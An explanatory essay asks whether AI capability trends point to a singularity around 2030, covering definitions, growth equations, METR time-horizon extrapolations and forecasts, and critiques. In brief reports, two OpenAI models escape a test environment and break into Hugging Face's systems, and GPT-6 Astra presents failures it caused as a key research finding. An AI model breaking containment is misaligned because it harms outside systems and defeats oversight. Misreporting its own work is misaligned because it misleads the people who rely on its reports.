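# Can the growth of AI capability be extrapolated to a singularity around 2030?

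## What a singularity is and what a growth curve can show

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI so fast that humans can no longer predict or control its progress. For most of its history, only a few mathematicians, science-fiction writers and futurists discussed the idea, but it has since spread to the companies that build the leading AI systems. On 25 July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Within a week, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney replied in *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that we are not. They argue that a singularity requires machines that repeatedly improve themselves and exceed human intelligence, and that current systems do neither. The disagreement is partly about what AI can do and partly about the word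 "singularity", which writers have used for several different events.

### The senses of the word

Most later versions of the singularity argument build on *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good did not call this a singularity or give an equation for the growth. Under his argument, each round of design could take a day or a decade, and the gains could grow or shrink from one round to the next.

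Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he used it for the point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected greater-than-human intelligence to cause it, whether that intelligence came from AI, computer networks, links between people and computers, or biology. In this sense, a singularity is a limit on foresight, which Vinge compared to an opaque wall that science-fiction writers had begun to meet when they tried to imagine the future. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century.

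In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described something broader, a period in which technology changes so quickly that it transforms human life irreversibly and people merge with their machines. He called it "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth" but said growth rates would stay finite. He predicted that computers would pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s and that growth would become almost vertical before the middle of the century. Taking the first date as his date for the Singularity could place it as much as two decades too early.

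In the older, mathematical sense, a singularity in growth is a finite date at which an equation gives an infinite value. No physical quantity becomes infinite in this way, so the equation must fail before that date. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, the economist Ihor Kendiukhov (2020) distinguished the two ideas as a "weak" singularity, where machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a "strong" one, where it approaches infinity in finite time. Kendiukhov read Good as anticipating the strong version. That seems too generous, since an explosion of the kind Good described could run for several rounds and then stop.

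### Four events that forecasts mix up

A forecast of "the singularity" may concern any of four events, and their dates can lie years apart.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as people, though definitions differ on which people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets the standard at the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks, which is a much lower bar than matching an expert in every field.

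Automated AI research means that AI systems do the work of the people who build AI. Definitions of this also vary in strictness. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities. They counted any system able to "meaningfully contribute" to the development of leading models as automating AI research, and chose this wording to avoid leading their interviewees. It loosens an earlier definition, which requires a system that can replace any remote research worker at a leading company. A good coding assistant arguably meets the looser definition but falls far short of the earlier one.

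Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best human experts in essentially every field. Genewein and colleagues ask for more: a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. (The year is there to stop the imaginary experts from building a superintelligence first and handing it the problem.)

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up as it proceeds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this loop can run through many AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres together, and need not be one program rewriting its own code. It also warns that a growing share of AI in research does not yet demonstrate such a loop, because each round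 of improvements has to add to the capacity for the next.

None of these events guarantees another. Automated research could come before AGI, since so much of the work is programming. One company scientist told Field and colleagues that a model that is really good at coding is already close to being good at machine-learning research. AGI could arrive without an explosion if experiments, chips or money limit the research. Steady growth in computing power might produce superintelligence without any feedback, and an explosion might stall before reaching superintelligence. Most of the 25 interviewees still described an explosion as the natural consequence of automating research. They agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when, and academics doubted explosive growth more than researchers at the leading companies did.

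The definition that Field and colleagues read to their interviewees had another problem, because it gave "exponential growth in AI capabilities" as the outcome of an explosion. Several AI trends already show exponential growth in the mathematical sense, so an explosion would have to be faster than exponential.

### The growth equation and its three cases

Let A be some measure of AI capability, and suppose that the speed at which A grows depends on how large A already is:

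dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the increase in A per unit of time. The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly A's growth depends on its current level. Economists use equations of this form for long-run growth, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Toby Ord, 2026) examines what happens when forecasters apply them to AI.

If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. At r = 0, A rises in a straight line, and at r = ½ it rises with the square of time. If r is exactly 1, A grows in proportion to its own size. This is exponential growth, and the doubling time (how long A takes to double) stays constant. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed of growth, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and A follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

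Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at first by 25% a year, compounded continuously. The exponential solution is e^(0.25t), and the solution for r = 2 is 1/(1 − 0.25t).

| Years elapsed | r = ½ | r = 1 (exponential) | r = 2 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.07 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 3.9 | 2.21 | 2.65 | 40 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

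The exponential curve doubles every 2.8 years for as long as the equation holds, and grows about 2.7-fold in the first four years. The hyperbolic curve doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, then in three, and so on, so it doubles infinitely many times within the same four years.

After one year, however, the three columns differ by about 5%, which is less than the uncertainty in most measurements of AI capability, so a short record does little to determine r. Kendiukhov also argues algebraically that some value of k fits any growth rate observed while humans do the engineering, so the trend alone cannot show what happens once AI takes over that work.

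The date depends heavily on that unknown exponent. For r above 1, the time until infinity is 1/((r − 1)g), where g is the starting growth rate. If g is 25% a year, this gives two years for r = 3, four for r = 2, eight for r = 1.5 and forty for r = 1.1. A forecaster who is sure that growth is faster than exponential, but unsure whether r is 1.1 or 2, is therefore left with two dates 36 years apart.

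Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real infinity. They expect the hyperbola to fit for some stretch, perhaps one covering a very large increase in capability, before a limit bends it into an S-shaped curve or the rounds of improvement stop getting shorter. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without a singularity. If dA/dt equals A times its own logarithm, A grows as a double exponential, in which the exponent grows exponentially, but A stays finite at every date. Kurzweil preferred this form because he thought a finite world can hardly yield infinite knowledge. Faster-than-exponential growth could therefore bring on a technological singularity, meaning progress too fast to follow, without a mathematical one.

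### What a date around 2030 requires

An exponential curve alone has no singularity of either kind. Any ten years of it look the same as any other ten once the vertical axis is rescaled. The place where a plotted exponential seems to bend, which Kurzweil called the "knee of the curve" and described as the point where growth turns explosive, depends on the graph's vertical scale. In Kurzweil's parable, lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1% of a lake when its owner leaves on holiday. Seven doublings later, they have covered the whole surface and killed the fish. The lilies doubled at a constant rate throughout, and the size of the lake determined when they covered it.

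Anyone who derives a date around 2030 from a trend has therefore added either a feedback that makes growth faster than exponential or a threshold, a level at which the consequences change, such as AGI or the ability to do AI research.

Kendiukhov's model has both, and its numbers show how much each contributes. It assumes that computers start with a hundredth of the human brain's processing power and double in speed every eighteen months, so they match the brain after ten years. AI then takes over the engineering, r becomes 2, and the model reaches infinity 2.2 years later, which is 2032 if the count starts in 2020. Kendiukhov offers the figures only as an illustration. That caution is right, because estimates of the brain's processing power run from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations a second, and each factor of ten moves the date by five years. The fastest machines of the time managed about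 10^17, so they had already passed the brain on the lowest estimate and were about forty years short of it on the highest.

The two additions need different evidence. A threshold forecast can be right even if growth never accelerates, provided that the forecaster has placed the threshold correctly and that the measured quantity is what matters for crossing it. A feedback forecast depends on r, and therefore on how much improvements in AI speed up further AI research.

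### What the curves measure

Most of the curves in these forecasts describe either what goes into AI models or how well the models do on tests. A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the network predicts enormous quantities of text piece by piece, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, software checks the answers, and further adjustments make successful attempts more likely. This works best on verifiable tasks, where a machine can check the result quickly, such as a proof or a program with tests. Ord credits such training with much of the recent progress and notes that performance may plateau where no such check exists. The weights stay fixed after training. As Riemer and Peter stress, a model in use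 does not learn from what it does, and a smarter one requires another training run.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware multiplies the compute available per dollar by about 1.5 each year and that spending grows about 2.5 times a year, so physical compute grows nearly fourfold a year. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less calculation, adds a gain they estimate at about threefold a year, though some studies put it as high as sixfold. Multiplying physical compute by this gain gives effective compute, whose growth they cautiously round to tenfold a year. If that continued to the end of the decade, developers would have about a thousand times as much effective compute as in 2026.

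This is exponential growth, and most of it comes from investment and human engineering. Treating it as feedback gives an absurd result, because with r = 2 and a starting rate of tenfold a year, the equation reaches infinity in about five months. A thousandfold increase in effective compute also doesn't determine how capable the models will be. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capability will rise linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between.

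Researchers measure AI capability with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it solves. This score cannot exceed 100%, so a benchmark stops being informative once models have mastered it. Forecasters avoid this limit by combining many benchmarks into one scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does, or by measuring the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete.

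The choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. Elo is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Exponential progress on a benchmark may therefore partly reflect the choice of scale. It is harder to create or remove a mathematical singularity by changing the scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

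Forecasters read these curves in three ways. Those who expect a singularity around 2030 think that, on current trends, AI will be able to automate its own research within a few years, and that feedback will then speed up progress. Others accept much of the trend but argue that current models lack abilities needed to automate research, such as learning from experience after training, and that developing these will take additional years. A third group expects growth to level off as costs rise and returns diminish, so that AI becomes very useful without runaway progress.

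## The case for a singularity around 2030

The argument for a singularity around 2030 has five premises:

1. The inputs to AI development, mainly compute and research effort, are growing exponentially.
2. AI capability has risen along with them.
3. Both trends will continue for some years.
4. Within those years, AI will become able to do AI research.
5. Progress will then accelerate, and superintelligence will soon follow.

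Researchers can measure the growth of inputs and the rise in test results, but the other three premises are inferences. Someone who accepts all but the last premise should expect automated AI research by about 2030, but no singularity.

The heads of the leading AI companies hold versions of this view. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2026 that if exponential progress continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in June that AGI was only a few years away. Both have a commercial interest in promoting AI. Benjamin Todd quotes them in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article that the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. He thinks they are too optimistic but defends much of their reasoning, and his article is one of the fullest statements of the case.

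### How inputs have become capability

Todd estimates that effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, slightly faster than the tenfold that Genewein and colleagues suggest. At Todd's rate, by around 2028 developers could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Effective compute grew by the same factor between GPT-2 and GPT-4. GPT-2, a 2019 model, could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, while GPT-4 could beat most high-school students at college entrance exams. Todd expects another increase of this size to bring major gains but does not claim to know how large they will be.

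Developers have turned these inputs into capability in four ways, which Todd calls the drivers of progress. The first was larger pretraining runs, and the second was reinforcement learning, which taught models to reason. GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer. In 2024, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn a later model, GPT-4o, into o1, which scored 70%, about the same as those experts. Reinforcement learning can also produce its own training data. Developers give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the solutions that pass an automatic check, and train the next model on them. That model can solve harder problems, and its solutions become training data for its successor.

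Models have also become more capable by thinking for longer. OpenAI's models wrote more than 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) while working on a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Todd equates this with over a thousand years of human thought. The most recent source of improvement is agent scaffolding, software that gives a model a memory and tools and feeds back the result of each action, so it can follow a plan through many steps.

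Small gains in reliability greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. If errors are independent and the agent never repairs them, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time, and the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance rises from about 7 to 69. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can manage, so task length grows exponentially if the error rate falls by a constant percentage each year.

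Todd expects all four drivers to keep working until at least 2028, and at least one new driver to appear by 2030. For example, when pretraining seemed to be slowing in 2024, reasoning models kept progress going. This argument generalizes from a few cases, but it is reasonable while spending and research staff keep growing. Todd does not think either can grow at the current rate much beyond 2030, and concludes that AGI will probably arrive by about then or take much longer.

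### Working the extrapolation

The most common way to forecast when AI research will be automated is to extrapolate the trend in models' time horizons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them software tasks and compares their success rates with the time human experts need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in expert time, at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

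Suppose that AI can do AI research once it can complete tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. Growing from the starting value of 12 hours to 2,000 is a 167-fold increase, or 7.4 doublings. Todd puts the doubling time at seven months before 2024 and four months since. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The table applies these three rates to the working year and two other thresholds.

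| Task length | Doublings needed | Every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2027 | Spring 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2028 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 9.0 | Spring 2031 | Early 2029 | Autumn 2028 |

The choice of threshold matters about as much as the choice of doubling time. Raising the threshold from month-long tasks to three-year tasks delays the forecast by 21 months if the doubling time is four months, and by three years if it is seven months. Todd thinks a model that can do month-long tasks may already be close to a human machine-learning engineer in productivity. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote in August 2026 that it was unclear which time horizon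 would let a company do without its programmers, or whether any finite one would.

The starting value is uncertain too. METR had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of them were only guesses, so the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a four-month doubling time, that interval means the horizon would reach a working year between autumn 2027 and the end of 2028. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling times moved by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 shifts the date by only five months if the horizon doubles every four months, or eight if it doubles every seven, whereas switching between those two doubling times shifts it by nearly two years.

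Later measurements do not settle whether time horizons are doubling every seven months or every four. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases or measure them late. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Todd puts the best models of September 2026 at "over 16 hours", the most the original tasks could measure. Starting from 12 hours in February, the seven-month trend gives about 24 hours by September and the four-month trend about 40, so Todd's figure is compatible with both.

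Todd also reports that these models could do roughly three-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Reaching a working year at that reliability would take 9.4 more doublings, which would happen by autumn 2029 if the doubling time is four months and by early 2032 if it is seven. An AI that fails half its year-long projects might still be useful to a company that can run many copies and tell which ones succeeded. It would be much less useful where checking the result takes nearly as long as doing the work.

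These dates all assume a constant doubling time. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of compute and can no longer grow faster than the total. Todd says reinforcement learning already accounts for most training compute. If the doubling time stays at four months until the end of 2026 and then returns to seven, the working-year date becomes autumn 2029.

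The trend could also accelerate. Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the last, perhaps because an AI that can plan a month of work has already learned most of what it needs for a year. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year in late 2027 and becomes infinite in June 2029. This would be a mathematical singularity in the measure, but unlike infinite computing power it would not be absurd, because an AI that succeeds half the time at tasks of any length has an infinite 50% horizon. Such an AI need not be superintelligent.

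A longer time horizon also doesn't imply a proportionate gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was much easier for AI models than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Other extrapolations that reach 2030

The same trend can sound far more dramatic when expressed as a multiple of earlier models' capability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) projects that by 2030 AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model. It measures capability by the length of task that a model completes with 80% probability, and extends a seven-month doubling time fitted to models from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a 5,000-fold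 increase requires just over twelve doublings, or about seven years.

The projection is modest when converted to task length in hours. If GPT-4 could do one-minute tasks at 80% reliability, which is a rough guess, a model 5,000 times more capable could do 83-hour tasks, or about two weeks of work. On the same guess, the projected curve would have reached only about one hour by September 2026, when Todd put the best models at three hours. So the projection may be too slow, although a 5,000-fold increase sounds extreme. O'Neill and colleagues use the projection to warn against developing AI in an economy that depends on growth. They do not derive a singularity date from it, and they caution that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks.

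Todd also extrapolates revenue. The leading AI companies together earn about $100 billion a year, and if this keeps tripling annually, it will reach $10 trillion around the end of 2030. Todd thinks systems earning this much would be close to AGI, but calls the threshold an order-of-magnitude guess. Todd considers $1 trillion too low and $100 trillion too high. On the same trend, revenue would reach those figures in late 2028 and early 2033.

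In an older version of the case, *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, Turchin (2021) looks for agreement among different kinds of evidence and estimates about a 10% chance of "dangerous AI" before 2030. The term covers AI that could cause a global catastrophe, for instance by defeating people in most conflicts or helping them build weapons of mass destruction, even if it falls short of AGI. Turchin wants the earliest plausible date because safety work has to be ready by then, just as engineers need to know when a bridge might first collapse rather than the average time to collapse. The estimate is therefore not a median forecast for a singularity.

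Turchin calls the five indicators behind it partly independent:

- Hardware equivalent to a human brain becomes available to AI researchers in the 2020s.
- Trends in the size and performance of neural networks reach roughly human level around 2025.
- Surveys of experts give about a 10% chance of AGI before 2030.
- Hyperbolic curves fitted to long-run history reach infinity between about 2025 and 2030.
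- The number of people working on or thinking about AI doubles every five to ten years, so a randomly chosen one is likely to live near the end of AI research, perhaps a decade before it.

The agreement among these arguments is weaker than it looks. The surveyed experts already knew about the hardware and neural-network trends, so their answers are not separate evidence. A hyperbola's equation must already have failed by the date at which it becomes infinite. The argument about a randomly chosen observer fails because anyone living through steady exponential growth could use it at any time and would always conclude that the end was about a decade away. The hardware and neural-network trends are the main evidence, and the forecasts of 2026 use more direct measurements of both.

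### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed forecasts of this kind. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes a scenario in which automated AI research leads to superhuman AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

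The AI Futures Project first forecasts when AI will reach the level of an automated coder, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved the median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the project preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, rather than time horizons.

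In a simplified version of that calculation, Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, meaning that AI doubled programmers' speed, and assumed that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. In this model, AI's contribution, the uplift minus 1, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. But nobody has measured the present uplift well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, whereas Anthropic's employees put it at about 4 in a survey. Starting in August 2026, an uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 gives autumn 2027.

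The newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), is much more aggressive. It followed an investigation in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which amounts to superintelligence in the sense used here. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

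Six methods support the date for a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extending recent progress in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the rise in uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
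| A simple model that assumes software feedback alone causes an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The project's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These results are not independent. Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as their biggest single source of evidence, and several of the methods use Anthropic's data or its employees' estimates. If Anthropic's recent pace turns out to be temporary, most of the dates will shift later.

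The February 2027 result needs particular caution. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. The restricted model's forecast therefore comes from a small minority of the original runs. When Lifland and colleagues also require the runs to match a lower estimate of acceleration for May 2026, the forecast moves later. They have not settled why their model missed the acceleration, and they published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. The METR finding is still a good reason to expect automated research sooner than they did in August, but it is weak evidence for a particular month.

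Others who take the finding seriously have changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development. Todd's October estimate, which predates the METR report, gives 40% to AI with transformative effects within the next few years, 30% to a later arrival before 2036, and 30% to all other outcomes. Todd warns that each figure can change by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

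### From automated research to an explosion

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up the next. Crossing a task-length threshold does not by itself cause this. If the time horizon doubles every four months both before and after it reaches a working year, AI becomes able to do long research projects, but growth stays exponential at the same rate. A one-off doubling of that rate would not be enough either. Four years of progress would take two, and growth would continue exponentially at the new rate.

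In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) regards the report on the investigation at Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and as moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. The evidence for acceleration is weaker because experiments might still need more compute than the automated researchers can get. Davidson considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

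Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the next step, from superhuman AI research to superiority in every field. In the AI Futures Project's model, this step is one more milestone of AI research. Many people who expect a later date think this step depends on something else, such as collecting data in fields outside AI. METR studied AI research at one company, so its findings cannot show which view is right. The last premise therefore has the least direct evidence, although the 2027 dates for superintelligence depend on it.

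Those who accept the premise expect a very short interval. Todd thinks the feedback could deliver three to five years of progress in less than one year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

### The claim that the singularity has begun

Sam Altman's claim of July 2026 goes further than any of these forecasts. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Altman did not define the term, so whether his claim is true depends on which definition is used.

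In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested several definitions of a singularity. He was replying to Altman and to Elon Musk, who had said much the same in January. If a singularity means growth beyond human control, Marcus answers that people can still switch the systems off, and that someone at OpenAI had launched the Hugging Face attack as part of a test without the usual safeguards. If it means that people merge with machines, as Kurzweil expects, this has not happened. Marcus also thinks the future has not become impossible to foresee. To judge whether AI has become Good's ultraintelligent machine, he uses a list of ten achievements from an earlier bet and finds that current AI can manage at most two. He does not expect a singularity this decade.

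Riemer and Peter of the University of Sydney, who also rejected Altman's claim, concede that models already help to generate training data and write the software around them. They do not count this as self-improvement, because people start each round and no model edits its own weights. Their test is too strict, since recursive self-improvement does not require a model to rewrite itself. METR later estimated that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress, which also suggests that some feedback was already under way in 2026.

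Altman's claim is most plausible if it means that recursive self-improvement has begun in a partial form. But this changes the meaning of "singularity" from a period when progress outruns human prediction or control to the early stage of a process that might lead to one. Under the new meaning, AI that makes its developers twice as productive would qualify even if growth levelled off a year later.

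## The case for delay from what current models lack

Many people who expect a singularity well after 2030 accept that compute, test scores and time horizons have grown as fast as the forecasts assume, but dispute that AI will soon be able to do AI research. They think research and most other skilled work require some abilities that have improved much more slowly than the ones being measured. If they are right, a singularity would not happen until AI gained those abilities, even if every measured trend continued.

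### How one slow ability sets the date

Suppose a job requires five abilities, and AI can take it over only when all five are good enough. If four reach the required level in 2027 and the fifth in 2034, AI can't take over the job until 2034. A forecaster who tracks the average could easily miss this. With four abilities at 100% of the required level and one at 20%, the average is 84%, so the job looks nearly automated even though the date depends entirely on the weakest ability.

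The average may not include the slow ability at all. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, give three reasons in *We tried to automate Epoch* why test scores run ahead of useful work: designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI models rather than people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Epoch AI's own index, the ECI, can also hide uneven abilities. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but was three points behind in software engineering. These gaps are small, and mathematics and software engineering both consist largely of verifiable tasks, whereas most of the disputed abilities are harder to test.

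When AI lacks an ability that a job requires, people can often do that part themselves, so the gap limits the speed-up from AI without preventing it. If AI does 80% of a research project in almost no time and people need as long as before for the other 20%, the project takes about a fifth of the time. If AI does 95%, it takes about a twentieth. METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate is therefore compatible with a serious gap in what models can do. An intelligence explosion is harder to reconcile with such a gap, because once the human share took up nearly all the time, further gains in the abilities that are improving quickly would save almost no time.

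### Learning on the job and from few examples

A model's weights stay fixed after training, so it cannot permanently learn from its work. During a task, it can use whatever is in its context window, which is the text it can read at once, and scaffolding, the software around the model, can save notes for the next task. These notes help, but they don't replace practice, just as a new employee who has read a predecessor's notes still lacks that person's experience.

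Developers partly make up for this by releasing new models every few months, each with more recent training data. A published discovery can therefore reach a model's weights fairly soon, but something a model works out inside one office will reach them only if the developer collects the records and trains on them. AI companies can do this with their own research, so the limitation may hold back automation less in AI research than in a hospital or a law firm.

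Models also need far more examples than people do. Meta trained its 2024 language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, whereas a teenager has heard perhaps 100 million words. Each example changes the weights only slightly, so a model needs many examples to learn a skill, and for some skills few examples exist. The internet holds an enormous amount of text, but much less that records how a research programme went from first idea to final result, including the wrong turns.

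Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, looks for what current models lack by comparing them with the brain. The brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a person reaches the age of 30 after about a billion seconds, so learning to be an adult takes about 10^24 operations. The training compute of leading AI models passed that amount in about 2023. For most tasks, developers can also supply as much data as a person sees in a lifetime. Erdil concludes that current models lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. The brain's algorithm has to fit in the human genome, so Erdil puts its size at much less than 100 megabytes.

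Recent models cope with unfamiliar situations better than this gap might suggest. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. He could find no public instructions for this. The model learned to control the keyboard's lights and joystick by studying two apps that already ran it, and its first attempt produced six playable games.

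Models can play a new video game, but people who have practised it are still far ahead. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to finish the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The game is almost ten years old and the models had read a great deal about it, so Epoch AI tried the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs, while top human players win about 95%. Critics doubt that models would improve quickly with practice, which a win rate doesn't measure.

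### Choosing what to work on

Toby Ord distinguishes proving theorems from finding fruitful questions. A model that proves a theorem starts from a statement somebody already thought worth proving, and a computer can check the proof. It may take years of work by other people to learn whether a question is fruitful. Reinforcement learning depends on quick feedback, so it can improve a model's ability to prove theorems much more easily than its ability to choose questions. Even spectacular results on famous problems are therefore weak evidence that AI can set a research agenda.

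AI research involves the same kind of choice. A company has many more ideas than it can afford to test, and researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to pick the promising ones. Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work offer some evidence about this. In the October 2026 round, as Mantell and Stewart describe it, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks in five areas:

- graphic design
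- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centres
- the design of research projects

Each model received about the same background information as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Graders applied the standards Epoch AI uses for its staff, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

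Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not put AI two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have satisfied the easier requirements first. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement.

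*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on the ECI. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This makes these weaknesses harder to train away, because a developer cannot simply train a model on the drafts it rates highest.

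The two rounds came less than a month apart. If their tasks and grading are comparable, Anthropic's best average rose by 17 points between them, while OpenAI's stayed the same. The ECI alone would not have revealed this difference. The sample is small, and one organization's staff judged the work by their own standards. But planning a study, interpreting its results and writing them up are also large parts of AI research, so the findings bear on the disputed premise more directly than most benchmarks do.

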